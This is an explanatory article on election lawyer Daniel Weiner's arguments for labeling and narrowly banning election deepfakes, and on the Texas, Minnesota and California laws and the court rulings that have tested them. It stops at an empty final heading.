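# Daniel I. Weiner on State Laws Against Deceptive AI Content in Elections

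## Who Daniel Weiner is and why he wants election deepfakes regulated

Daniel I. Weiner is an American election lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. Since 2023 he and his colleagues have argued that states should regulate deepfakes in election campaigns, meaning video, images or audio of a person's likeness or voice made or substantially changed with AI. They would require a label on most such material and ban only a few kinds. They would apply the same rules to other manipulated media, such as recordings altered with ordinary editing tools. More than 30 states now have laws on the subject, and opponents have challenged several in court.

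The Brennan Center for Justice lists Weiner as director of its Elections and Government Program. He worked on campaign finance before he turned to deepfakes. After Harvard Law School, he clerked for a federal appeals judge, practiced at the firm Jenner & Block, and then became senior counsel to Ellen Weintraub, a member of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. His earlier reports include *Citizens United Five Years Later* (2015) and *Fixing the FEC* (2019), according to a witness biography from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). This background is relevant because he treats deepfakes largely as a problem of political advertising, a field in which courts have spent half a century working out what government may require of speakers.

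Weiner has done most of his writing on AI with others. He wrote the main text, a December 2023 brief called *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena*, with his colleague Lawrence Norden. The election law scholar Rick Hasen (2023) posted the brief on his blog the day after it came out and remarked that it echoed many recommendations in his own book *Cheap Speech*. Weiner also co-wrote a longer report with four others, *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues 2025). He speaks on his own in a few press interviews from late 2023 and early 2024.

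Statements by Weiner from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The February 2025 report appears to be the latest text on AI under his name, and a colleague, Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026), presented the Center's recent tests of chatbots in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Weiner's views on later court rulings must therefore mostly be inferred from what he wrote before them.

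### The state laws

Texas and California passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan followed in 2023, and then came a rush. Weiner's explanation, in Good Morning America's *States are cracking down on deepfakes ahead of the 2024 election*, was that tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had put convincing fakes within reach of people with little money or skill. Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counted five states with laws before 2024 and 20 more by the time Montana acted. (Public Citizen is an advocacy group that campaigns for these laws.)

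By June 2026 the total had passed 30, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, put it at 31 in November. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of at least 29. The counts probably differ because they define deepfake laws differently. Wiley Rein, for instance, includes laws that give people a property-like right in their own face and voice.

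Most of the statutes are disclosure laws, which allow manipulated media if it is labeled as manipulated. Fewer are prohibitions, which forbid spreading certain manipulated media, often only in the weeks before an election. Congress has passed neither kind. In October 2023 the Brennan Center for Justice urged the FEC to apply its existing rules against "fraudulent misrepresentation" to AI impersonations of candidates in their rivals' ads, while conceding that a full answer would probably need Congress. Weiner did not want legislatures to wait for the federal government, telling NBC News late that year, "I don't think we can afford to wait." AlterNet reprinted his remarks in *'I don't think we can afford to wait'*.

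### What the First Amendment allows

False speech does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and the government prosecuted him under a statute that made lying about military decorations a crime. The Supreme Court struck the statute down. Four justices reasoned that the lies the law has always punished, such as fraud, perjury and defamation, involve harm beyond the falsehood itself, and that the normal remedy for a lie is a true reply. Two others reached the same result under a less demanding test and warned that criminal prosecution is especially dangerous in politics, since it can itself change the result of an election.

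Weiner stated the rule plainly in an NPR story, Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble* (2024): "generally speaking you can't just prohibit lying for its own sake." He added that there is no truth-in-advertising rule for political ads. A state has to name the harm it wants to prevent and fit the law to that harm.

How closely a law must fit its purpose depends on the kind of law. Laws aimed at the content of political speech usually face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. These laws often fail the tailoring requirement, since courts will strike down a ban if a label or a prompt rebuttal would work about as well. Federal appeals courts used this test to strike down older bans on false campaign statements in Minnesota (*281 Care Committee v. Arneson*,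 2014) and Ohio (*Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, 2016), though neither case involved AI. Lies about the mechanics of voting are treated differently. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

Disclosure rules get a milder test. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court struck down limits on campaign spending but upheld rules that made campaigns reveal their donors. It required only that the disclosure rules have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest. The Court later explained, in a passage Weiner and Norden quote, that disclosure does not "prevent anyone from speaking." But *Buckley* was about who pays for a message, and it is not obvious that the milder test also applies to deepfake labels,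 which require speakers to say something about the message itself. A judge later faced that question in the lawsuits over California's laws.

### Why regulate

Weiner and Norden begin their brief by asking what regulation is for. They put keeping the electorate informed and protecting the integrity of the voting process above any other goals.

To support the interest in an informed electorate, they rely on *Buckley*, which held that voters' ability to make informed choices among candidates is essential in a republic. That interest has long supported rules about who must put their name on an ad, and they think it would "almost certainly" support a rule requiring ads to label deepfakes. They also see a strong case for banning some deepfakes, such as fake depictions of a candidate that an opponent distributes, because they consider many deepfakes inherently deceptive and so less protected. The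 argument for bans is much shakier than the argument for labels. The Court accepted the interest in an informed public as a reason to require disclosure, and in *Alvarez*, which involved a deliberate lie, four justices still applied the most demanding scrutiny.

The integrity of voting is a firmer basis for bans. Weiner and Norden have in mind content that deliberately misleads people about where, when or how to vote, and content meant to make a result look illegitimate by showing fraud or other illegality that never happened. They connect claims of the second kind to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In January 2024, within weeks of the brief's publication, thousands of New Hampshire residents got a deceptive call in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, which told Democrats that their vote "makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The call was meant to keep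 people at home and did nothing to make Biden look bad, so a law that covers only fakes designed to damage a candidate could easily miss it.

Other specialists also worried about that gap. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, a policy organization, told Good Morning America that legislators had "perhaps over-calibrated" on imagery of candidates. He and other experts had briefed state election officials on six AI threats, including cloned voices of local officials and fake local news sites, and none involved impersonating a politician. This complaint applies less to the brief than to many of the statutes, because the brief's rule on voter deception applies regardless of whom the fake depicts.

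Weiner and Norden are more cautious about protecting candidates and election workers from malicious fakes. They take the harm seriously, citing the Georgia poll workers whom Rudy Giuliani defamed after the 2020 election. But a broad ban on fake depictions of public figures could chill legitimate criticism, and victims can often sue under existing laws. Public figures can win a defamation case if they prove "actual malice," meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Weiner and Norden suggest that in many cases it would make more sense to adapt these general laws to deepfakes.

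Weiner and Norden are also wary of regulating deepfakes just to improve political debate in general. A fake clip of the British politician Keir Starmer swearing at his staff drew 1.5 million views within days in 2023, when no election was near. They grant that deepfakes are easier to police than most disinformation, because a regulator has to determine only whether an event happened, not whether an opinion is misguided. But they doubt that courts would accept a general interest in better discourse as a reason for sweeping restrictions, and where a law does reach that far, they would lean towards requiring disclosure.

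### What to cover

The brief recommends rules for any convincing image, audio clip or video of an event or statement that did not occur, at least when it appears in a paid campaign ad. Many laws and bills of the time were narrower. Some covered only candidates, and the Texas law covers only video.

In the days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, fake audio recordings spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk about rigging the vote and doubling the price of beer. They circulated on Facebook, whose owner, Meta, had a rule on manipulated media that didn't cover them because it applied only to video. Other fake clips from the same days included a notice that AI had made them, but only 15 seconds into a 20-second recording. Šimečka's party lost to one led by a pro-Russian politician.

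Weiner told NPR there was "a plausible case" that the fake affected the outcome, but the evidence for that is thin. The brief reports only that some commenters speculated about an effect, and the winning party finished about five percentage points ahead, a large margin for a few late recordings to explain. The case shows the loophole in Meta's rule more clearly than it shows any effect on the vote. Meta's Oversight Board came to a similar view of the rule in February 2024, when it called the policy "incoherent" and criticized it for leaving out both fake audio and fakes made without AI.

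Weiner and Norden include non-AI editing because campaigns were deceiving people with it long before generative AI. In 2020, Trump's campaign altered photos of Biden to make him seem to be hiding alone during the pandemic, and Biden's campaign spliced video of Trump to make him seem to call the coronavirus a hoax. A video doctored to make House Speaker Nancy Pelosi appear drunk also went viral.

Gardner and Cleland later made the same point against state legislatures. They argue that a narrow definition of AI lets a bad actor tell the same lie with a different tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. The brief avoids the first problem by not making AI the test, and addresses the second by regulating only depictions of things that did not happen. The law would not normally cover a darkened photograph or a synthetic background, even though both can be nasty, because Weiner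 and Norden expect restrictions on them to be harder to defend. News reporting, parody and satire would be exempt.

Weiner and Norden would generally require labels, because courts are more likely to uphold them than bans. They would ban only the most harmful content, such as fakes meant to stop people from voting.

### Whom to cover

The brief first discusses candidates' campaigns and others who pay for campaign ads, including political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money to influence elections. Their business is persuading voters, and the law already requires them to disclose a good deal about their finances. By contrast, the brief warns that laws that could cover large numbers of ordinary people who post about politics are the "most apt to be challenged."

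Weiner and Norden would build on the federal campaign finance category of "electioneering communications," which covers paid broadcast, cable or satellite messages that refer to a candidate, target that candidate's voters and run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. They would extend this category to online ads. They also see a case for covering unpaid messages from campaigns and PACs, such as a fake of an opponent sent through WhatsApp. Online platforms would have lighter duties, such as keeping public records of political ads and taking reasonable steps to ensure that those ads carry the required labels.

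These priorities make sense for surviving a lawsuit, but a rule for paid campaign ads would not have covered the Slovak recordings, which spread as social media posts. The brief would also let states forbid *anyone* to spread fakes that mislead people about how to vote or that invent illegal acts to discredit an election. That might cover the fake audio of a party leader plotting to rig the vote, but not the fake audio of the same leader promising to raise the price of beer. *Deepfake 2024* (2024), a law article on the FEC's deadlock over the issue, points out that some of these fakes may come from abroad, which raises the question of whom a state could actually punish.

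### AI as a "threat amplifier"

In the brief and in interviews, Weiner calls AI a "threat amplifier" rather than a freestanding threat. Deceptive ads, voter suppression and attacks on election workers existed before deepfakes, and he and Norden write that they would continue even if AI content vanished. AI makes deceptive content cheaper to produce and improves its quality. The brief cites a professor who made a deepfake of himself in eight minutes for $11. A fake that appears just before the vote does more harm because journalists and campaigns have little time to expose it.

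The idea explains some of the brief's choices. If the danger lies in the deception, it makes sense to define the offense by what the fake depicts rather than by the software used to make it. A deepfake law can at best reduce how much AI amplifies that deception. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts from much the same diagnosis but contends that the focus on AI distracts from structural threats such as voter disenfranchisement. Weiner and Norden also say that policymakers should not lose sight of those broader problems, but they still call new rules on deepfakes "imperative."

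The 2024 election gave the skeptics some support. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) found little evidence that AI had affected the campaign as much as people had feared. Weiner and his co-authors on the 2025 report largely agreed that the worst cases "did not come to pass," but they expected the experiments of 2024 to become routine.

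They look right on that last point. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) reported that by early September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, had counted 164 ads made or enhanced with AI in the midterm campaign, backed by nearly $80 million in spending. Many did not disclose their use of AI, according to *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). Those figures measure how much campaigns use AI, not whether it moved votes. An incident in California's June primary fits Weiner's phrase more closely. Gardner and Cleland recount that the Los Angeles County registrar reported that AI had been used to alter public footage of ballot counting to support fraud claims. Stories about stolen ballots were not new there, and the original footage was real.

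## The bans in Texas and Minnesota

When Weiner and Norden published their brief in December 2023, Texas and Minnesota had already gone beyond requiring labels and made some election deepfakes a crime. Both laws remain in force. The current texts, in the Texas Legislature's *Election Code* and the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, differ on almost every point.

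| | Texas | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Video only | Video, audio and images |
| Who commits the offense | A person who makes the video and causes its publication | Anyone who spreads the deepfake or contracts to spread it |
| State of mind | Intent to deceive, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | Knowledge or reckless disregard that the item is fake, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence an election |
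| Pre-election window | Within 30 days of an election | Within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting starts |
| Maximum penalty | A year in jail | 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine for most first offenses; five years and $10,000 for a repeat within five years; loss of nomination or office for state and local candidates |
| Exceptions | None | Consent of the person depicted; stations that federal law requires to air a candidate's ad |

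The Texas offense is the narrower of the two. McCoy and Ovtchinnikova (2024), political lawyers at the firm Venable, concluded in *Synthetic Content, Real Regulations* that someone who merely hosts or republishes a video is not liable, because the offense requires a person to both make the video and cause its publication. The bill's sponsor wanted the offense to be narrow. In his statement in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), he conceded that the state probably could not ban the technology altogether but argued that it could protect elections.

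That statement is about AI, which the statute never mentions. The statute defines a deepfake video as one made to deceive that seems to show "a real person performing an action that did not occur in reality." Read literally, this covers a video doctored with ordinary editing software. It is less clear whether speaking counts as "performing an action." The law does not cover audio, so the fake Biden call in New Hampshire would not have violated it. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have added images, audio and written text, but the code still has its 2019 wording.

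Minnesota defines a deepfake as any recording or image so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows someone saying or doing something they did not. The maker must have relied mainly on technical means, which excludes human impersonators. The person depicted need not be a candidate, so a cloned voice of a county election official could count. Prosecutors, the person depicted and any candidate likely to be harmed can ask a court to stop the deepfake from spreading.

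The legislature rewrote parts of this law in 2024. *Minnesota House Bill 4772*, a copy in the AI law database AGORA that preserves the deleted words, shows that the new periods replaced the original window of 90 days before any election. Some later accounts mistakenly treat them as additions. Absentee voting in Minnesota starts 46 days before an election, so the window before a general election is now about half as long, while the period before conventions is new. The amendment also made careless sharing harder to punish. A prosecutor must now show at least reckless disregard, whereas before it was enough that a person "reasonably should know" the item was fake.

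Minnesota legislators did not adopt an exemption, proposed in another 2024 bill, for websites, social media platforms and news outlets whose only role was to distribute prohibited political ads. The enacted exception covers only broadcasters and cable systems, and only when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's message.

### The brief's case for bans

Weiner and Norden favor banning the most harmful fakes outright, partly because they see three weaknesses in labels. Some viewers will not notice them, and people can strip them out before passing a video on. Label rules are also hard to enforce for online ads aimed at small groups, because few humans review those ads.

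They are more tentative about laws as broad as those in Texas and Minnesota. Such bans "could also be defensible," they write, but should probably apply only during certain periods before an election and have clear exceptions for parody and other speech that does not deceive.

The first two reasons are good. The third is weaker, because an ad that nobody reviews can escape a ban as easily as a labeling rule. Enforcing a ban also requires identifying the person responsible and proving what that person knew and intended.

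The pre-election window helps a state defend its law because it reduces the amount of speech affected and focuses the law on the weeks when a victim has least time to reply. But people most want to argue about candidates in those same weeks, and courts protect campaign speech more strongly than almost any other kind. Limiting a ban to a short window also doesn't show that a label or a prompt rebuttal would have failed.

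The brief mistakenly lists Minnesota among the places whose laws make an exception for parody and satire. The version of Minnesota's law in force when Weiner and Norden wrote, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023), has no such exception, and neither does the current one. They may have been thinking of the law's "so realistic" definition, which leaves out obvious jokes. But a true exception would protect satire even when it looks real, while the definition protects it only if a reasonable person would not be fooled.

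The brief supports broad bans only if they clearly exempt parody, and neither state's law does. Texas comes closer because its law requires intent to deceive, which a satirist who expects the audience to get the joke doesn't have. Minnesota's law does not require that intent.

### *Kohls v. Ellison*

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On July 26, 2024, he posted a mock campaign ad on YouTube in which an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." He labeled it as parody, and a notice disclosed that sounds or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated. Elon Musk shared the video on his platform, X, without saying that it was a parody or AI-generated. Mary Franson, a Republican member of the Minnesota House, then shared Musk's post, also without a label.

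In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kohls's lawyers say the video had more than 100 million views. They also point out that the word "PARODY" was in the video's YouTube title but not in the video itself. The episode is a fair illustration of the brief's concern about labels, since the video spread across the internet mostly without its label.

Kohls, who had sued over California's laws, joined Franson in suing Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in September 2024. They argued that the law violated the First Amendment and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block enforcement during the lawsuit.

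Ellison's defense relied partly on two expert declarations that both concluded that true speech is not enough to counteract deepfakes, a central question under strict scrutiny. One of them, by Professor Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented. According to the challengers' case page, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), Judge Laura Provinzino struck that declaration on January 10, 2025, and denied the injunction the same day, leaving the law in effect.

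The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the denial on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reproduces much of the opinion. The judges held that Kohls lacked standing to sue, which requires a real or imminent injury from the law. They said a reasonable person would not mistake a video labeled as parody for a real recording, so Kohls's videos were not deepfakes under the statute and the law did not threaten him with injury.

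Kohls also argued that the law would deter other people from sharing his work and so cost him income. The judges accepted that such an injury could support a lawsuit but found no evidence that anyone had held back. Users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label and the judges thought a reasonable person could believe Harris had really said those things. But she had waited 16 months after the law passed to sue, which undercut her claim that she needed urgent help, and she had voted for the law. She replied that the 2024 amendments had changed the situation and that there had been no federal elections in 2023. The court answered that the basic prohibition had stayed the same and Minnesota had held state and local elections that year.

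The court did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. The plaintiffs' lawyers had said they wanted guidance on that question, but Chief Judge Steven Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on questions it does not need to decide. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction despite her delay, and Kohls can offer more evidence of harm. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state may enforce the law in the meantime.

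In their petition to the full Eighth Circuit, the challengers argued that the three judges had invented an exception for labeled parody. They also argued that the judges had used the wrong test for standing by asking whether the law actually forbade the planned speech, when Supreme Court precedent lets a speaker sue if a law "arguably" forbids it.

This second point is persuasive. Senator Amy Klobuchar had complained that the Harris video broke X's rules on misleading media, and fact-checkers had thought it necessary to tell the public that it was not real. If informed people can disagree about whether the video was deceptive, a prosecutor might have disagreed with the judges too. A federal court's reading of a state statute also does not bind Minnesota's courts. The Eighth Circuit nevertheless denied rehearing, and the case is now on hold for possible coordination with X's lawsuit.

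The ruling has a practical effect that fits Weiner's preferences. If a clear parody label takes a video outside the statute, the Minnesota ban works much like a disclosure law for satirists who label their work. But a small notice that AI helped make a video might not persuade a judge that no reasonable viewer would believe the video.

### *X Corp. v. Ellison*

Musk's company, X Corp., filed its own challenge in April 2025. It told the AP that the law "would criminalize innocuous, election-related speech, including humor." X made constitutional claims and also relied on Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that generally shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

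Judge Provinzino, who is also hearing this case, paused the constitutional claims in July 2025 while the Kohls appeal was pending, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*. She let the Section 230 claim proceed, and X asked her to rule that federal law overrides the state ban.

She refused in December 2025. As MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains, she held that X lacked standing for the claim because it had not shown that it was likely to break the law, which requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. X had said it took a back seat and left its users to correct misleading posts, and its lawyer conceded that the court papers did not show it spreading deepfakes with that intent. The judge therefore did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law, and her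 ruling did not affect the First Amendment claim.

Her reasoning helps platforms somewhat, even though X lost. If a company that merely carries users' posts lacks the required intent, it gets part of the protection that the unsuccessful 2024 exemption would have provided. But that protection is less secure than an exemption written into the law, because it depends on what a prosecutor can prove about the company's intent.

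X has since amended its complaint. In September 2026, Ellison asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

As Fortune (2026) noted in July, Minnesota's law had so far survived X's challenge, but that is weak evidence that the law is constitutional. The judges turned Kohls away because he used a label, Franson because she was late, and X because it had not shown the required intent. A plaintiff who plans to post unlabeled satire and sues promptly would avoid all three problems.

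### The Texas ruling

The Texas law has a different history, which at least one critic has misreported. *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported that a Texas court had declared the state's deepfake law unconstitutional in September 2024. The court had actually struck down a neighboring offense.

Section 255.004 of the Texas Election Code defines several crimes, including one about deepfake videos in subsection (d). *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), a Texas Court of Criminal Appeals case that involved neither video nor AI, concerned subsection (b), which forbids knowingly representing that a campaign message comes from "a source other than its true source." Stafford, a Democratic activist, faced charges over text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign and that identified the Republicans in nonpartisan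 local races.

Some of the court's reasoning could still threaten the deepfake offense. Both subsections require an intent "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election," and so does Minnesota's law. The court considered that phrase far too broad, since "influencing elections is the essence of political speech." The phrase would cover even a message reminding people to vote in Saturday's primary. The court added that false statements and parody are probably protected.

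Prosecutors could reasonably reply that the court objected to subsection (b) mainly because it criminalized truthful and anonymous speech. A lower court had given the example of a campaign volunteer who sends accurate texts from an anonymized number. The deepfake offense avoids that problem because it covers only videos made to deceive about something that did not happen.

It may also fare better on whether true speech is an adequate remedy. Texas had argued that a misleading message does its damage as soon as it goes out, and the court acknowledged that this may sometimes be true, according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024). That argument is stronger for a fake video released the night before an election than for a text message with a false sender. The dissenting judge, Kevin Yeary, wrote that attributing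 a message to a false source is arguably a kind of fraud that the First Amendment does not protect. Texas could make a similar argument about deepfakes, but it would have to persuade a court that rejected his view by a wide margin.

### Vagueness, punishment and resharing

Critics often attack the two laws together, but their best arguments apply mainly to Minnesota.

Reason complains that terms such as "deep fake" and "disseminate" are vague. "Disseminate" is clear enough, and ordinary readers would take it to include reposting. It is harder to predict what a reasonable person would believe. In the Harris video, the imitation voice calls her own work on the border catastrophic, and many viewers would recognize that as satire even without a label. Yet the Eighth Circuit thought a reasonable person could take the unlabeled version as real. Deadpan satirists cannot easily tell in advance whether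 a ban covers their work.

The intent requirement does little to help them, because nearly everyone who posts about a candidate hopes to influence the election. Someone who shares a clip they know is fake, assuming everyone else will see the joke, could meet every element of the Minnesota offense. The Texas judges in *Stafford* objected to this kind of uncertainty, writing that citizens should not have to depend on "the sense of humor, kindness, or leniency of prosecutors."

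The uncertainty matters more because the penalties are criminal. The challengers warn in their petition of up to five years in prison, although that maximum applies only to repeat offenders. Forfeiture of office is the more serious concern. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) argued in the original complaint that the severity of this penalty is unprecedented. It may be less novel than that, since the statute refers to an existing section of Minnesota's campaign law for the procedure. But a court could still remove a winning candidate over a social media post. Two justices raised this danger in *Alvarez*, and Minnesota's statute makes removal mandatory for a convicted winner.

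Weiner and Norden anticipated the objection about resharing when they warned about laws that cover ordinary people who post about politics. Minnesota's ban applies to anyone who shares a deepfake, paid or unpaid, and Franson's lawsuit arose from a single repost. The Texas law avoids this problem by punishing only people who make the video and get it published. But a person who knowingly spreads someone else's fake to thousands of voters on the eve of an election commits no offense under it.

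## California's laws and the case for labels

California relies on labels far more than Texas or Minnesota does, so the lawsuits over its laws test the part of Weiner's approach that he and his co-authors consider most likely to survive a court challenge. The state passed its first election deepfake law in 2019, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed three more on September 17, 2024. Seven weeks earlier, he had responded to Kohls's Harris parody by writing on X that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal."

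### Four laws

| Law | Whom it binds | What it does | Role of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 730 (2019) | Anyone who spreads deceptive audio or images of a candidate within 60 days of an election | Lets the candidate sue | Lifts the ban |
| AB 2839 (2024) | Anyone who spreads deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election | Lets anyone who receives the content sue | Lifts the ban for satire and for candidates' fakes of themselves |
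| AB 2655 (2024) | Large online platforms | Makes them act on deceptive posts that users report | Platforms must label some posts and remove others |
| AB 2355 (2024) | Campaign committees, including PACs | Makes them disclose ads that AI generated or substantially altered | The label is the whole requirement |

AB 730 forbids a campaign from spreading a deceptive recording of its opponent unless the recording carries a notice of the manipulation, so it is both a prohibition and a disclosure law. A judge who treats it as a disclosure rule might apply the milder test from *Buckley*, but one who treats it as a ban with an exception would apply strict scrutiny.

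AB 2839 went further. Besides fakes of candidates, it covered fakes of election officials, voting machines and ballots that were "reasonably likely" to falsely undermine confidence in a result, and it continued to apply to these for 60 days after the election. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it.

Under AB 2839, a label protected satirists, broadcasters and candidates who made fakes of themselves. It did not exempt someone who made a serious fake of an opponent, though a clear label might still have persuaded a court that no reasonable person would take the fake for a real recording. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) oversimplified a little when it described the law as a ban on deceptive ads unless they carried a label.

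The label for satire also had to stay on screen for the whole video, in type at least as large as the largest other text. According to Kohls's lawyers, in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, legislators had replaced an earlier exemption for parody with this requirement.

AB 2655 gave platforms 36 hours to answer a report and 72 hours to remove or label a post that broke the rules. Because candidates and officials could sue a platform for doing too little, but nobody could sue over excessive removals, a cautious company would have had good reason to delete doubtful posts.

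### Why Weiner and his co-authors prefer labels

In their 2025 report, Panditharatne and colleagues call labels the best way to keep voters informed without unduly burdening political speech. In their legal argument, they compare labels to campaign finance disclosure, as Weiner and Norden did in 2023. A voter who sees a labeled deepfake still gets the message and also learns that the event shown did not happen.

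But a deepfake label also tells viewers not to believe what they are seeing, so a speaker may reasonably see it as an attack on the message. Lawyers call a government order to say something "compelled speech," and courts are often hostile to it.

### The October 2024 injunction

Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the bills. Two weeks later, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked almost all of AB 2839 in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). California did not dispute Kohls's standing, so Mendez went straight to the constitutional question that the Eighth Circuit later avoided in the Minnesota case.

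California compared AB 2839 to defamation law. Mendez rejected the comparison because defamation requires real harm to a reputation, whereas AB 2839 required only likely harm to something as vague as a candidate's "electoral prospects." He thought even AI-generated estimates of voter turnout might count as content that undermined confidence in an election. He also pointed to less restrictive remedies, including rebuttal and lawsuits under existing laws on defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement.

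Mendez objected separately to the label requirement. A notice in the required type size would have filled the entire screen of Kohls's video. He held that this forced satirists to deliver a message that overwhelmed their own, and that the rule would fail even under the less strict test for disclosure requirements.

But he wrote that labeling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster," and he used them as an example of something less restrictive than a ban. He also let stand one rule, which he considered reasonable, requiring a spoken notice at the beginning and end of an audio recording and every two minutes in between.

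Weiner and his co-authors were working from this ruling in February 2025. They described the blocked law as "unduly broad" and noted that it had only "some disclosure elements." In a fair reading of the October order, they wrote that states would still have "much greater leeway" to require labels than to ban deepfakes, whether or not the decision stood.

### The rulings of August 2025

X, the video platform Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and commentator Kelly Chang Rickert had joined the litigation by the next summer. Mendez heard arguments on both laws on August 5, 2025, and ruled against AB 2655 from the bench.

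Mendez relied entirely on Section 230, which bars states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. He reasoned that deciding whether to keep, remove or label a post is a publisher's work, so California could not make platforms liable for deciding wrongly. A state Senate committee had warned legislators that the bill would probably face this challenge. Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* that the state had defended the law by arguing that the deepfakes it covered were unprotected lies that caused "specific tangible harms." Mendez did not need to decide whether that argument was right.

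The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble. But California then agreed not to enforce the law against any platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. That agreement, recorded in the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

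This ruling casts doubt on the 2025 report's suggestion that states could require large platforms to find and label deceptive election content and to give the people affected a way to report it. AB 2655 imposed much the same requirements. Congress could impose them because it can amend Section 230, but Section 230 would block a similar state law wherever judges agree with Mendez.

His ruling on AB 2839 followed on August 29, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Mendez cited the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, credited research showing that political deepfakes can influence voters, and agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. But he ruled against the law because it did not fit that interest closely enough.

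One defect was that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. Courts call this viewpoint discrimination and rarely allow it. The law also had easier rules for broadcasters and for candidates depicting themselves than for people like Kohls. It was also vague. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

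Mendez's ruling on labels went well beyond his earlier order. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke." California had asked him to treat the satire label like a campaign finance disclosure, but he answered that satire is nothing like campaign finance. He added that strict scrutiny would apply even if the two were alike, because any law that compels noncommercial speech triggers that test.

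The state then offered to drop the type-size rule. Mendez refused because what remained would have required labels on jokes and on candidates' fakes of themselves, but not on serious fakes meant to deceive. For a similar reason, he threw out the audio rule, which he had left in place in October.

### What is left

The October order stopped the state from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839 against anyone. The final injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, probably because the Supreme Court had restricted broader injunctions that June. The law still formally applies to everyone else, but any defendant could cite a ruling that the whole statute is unconstitutional.

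California appealed on September 19, 2025. It filed its opening brief with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in January 2026, and its opponents replied in March. The appeal appears to be still undecided. It also appears to concern only AB 2655, and may well leave out the satire label. MediaPost's *California To Court* reports that the state asked the court to reinstate AB 2655. If California wins, the agreement to leave other platforms alone will end, and judges may have to consider the free speech claims that Mendez set aside.

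The case did not cover the other two laws. This matters most for AB 2355, the closest of the four to what Weiner recommends. It applies to organizations that pay for political ads, and it requires a label but bans nothing. The litigation over the two challenged laws gives little indication of whether AB 2355 would survive a challenge of its own.

### Do labels still have more leeway?

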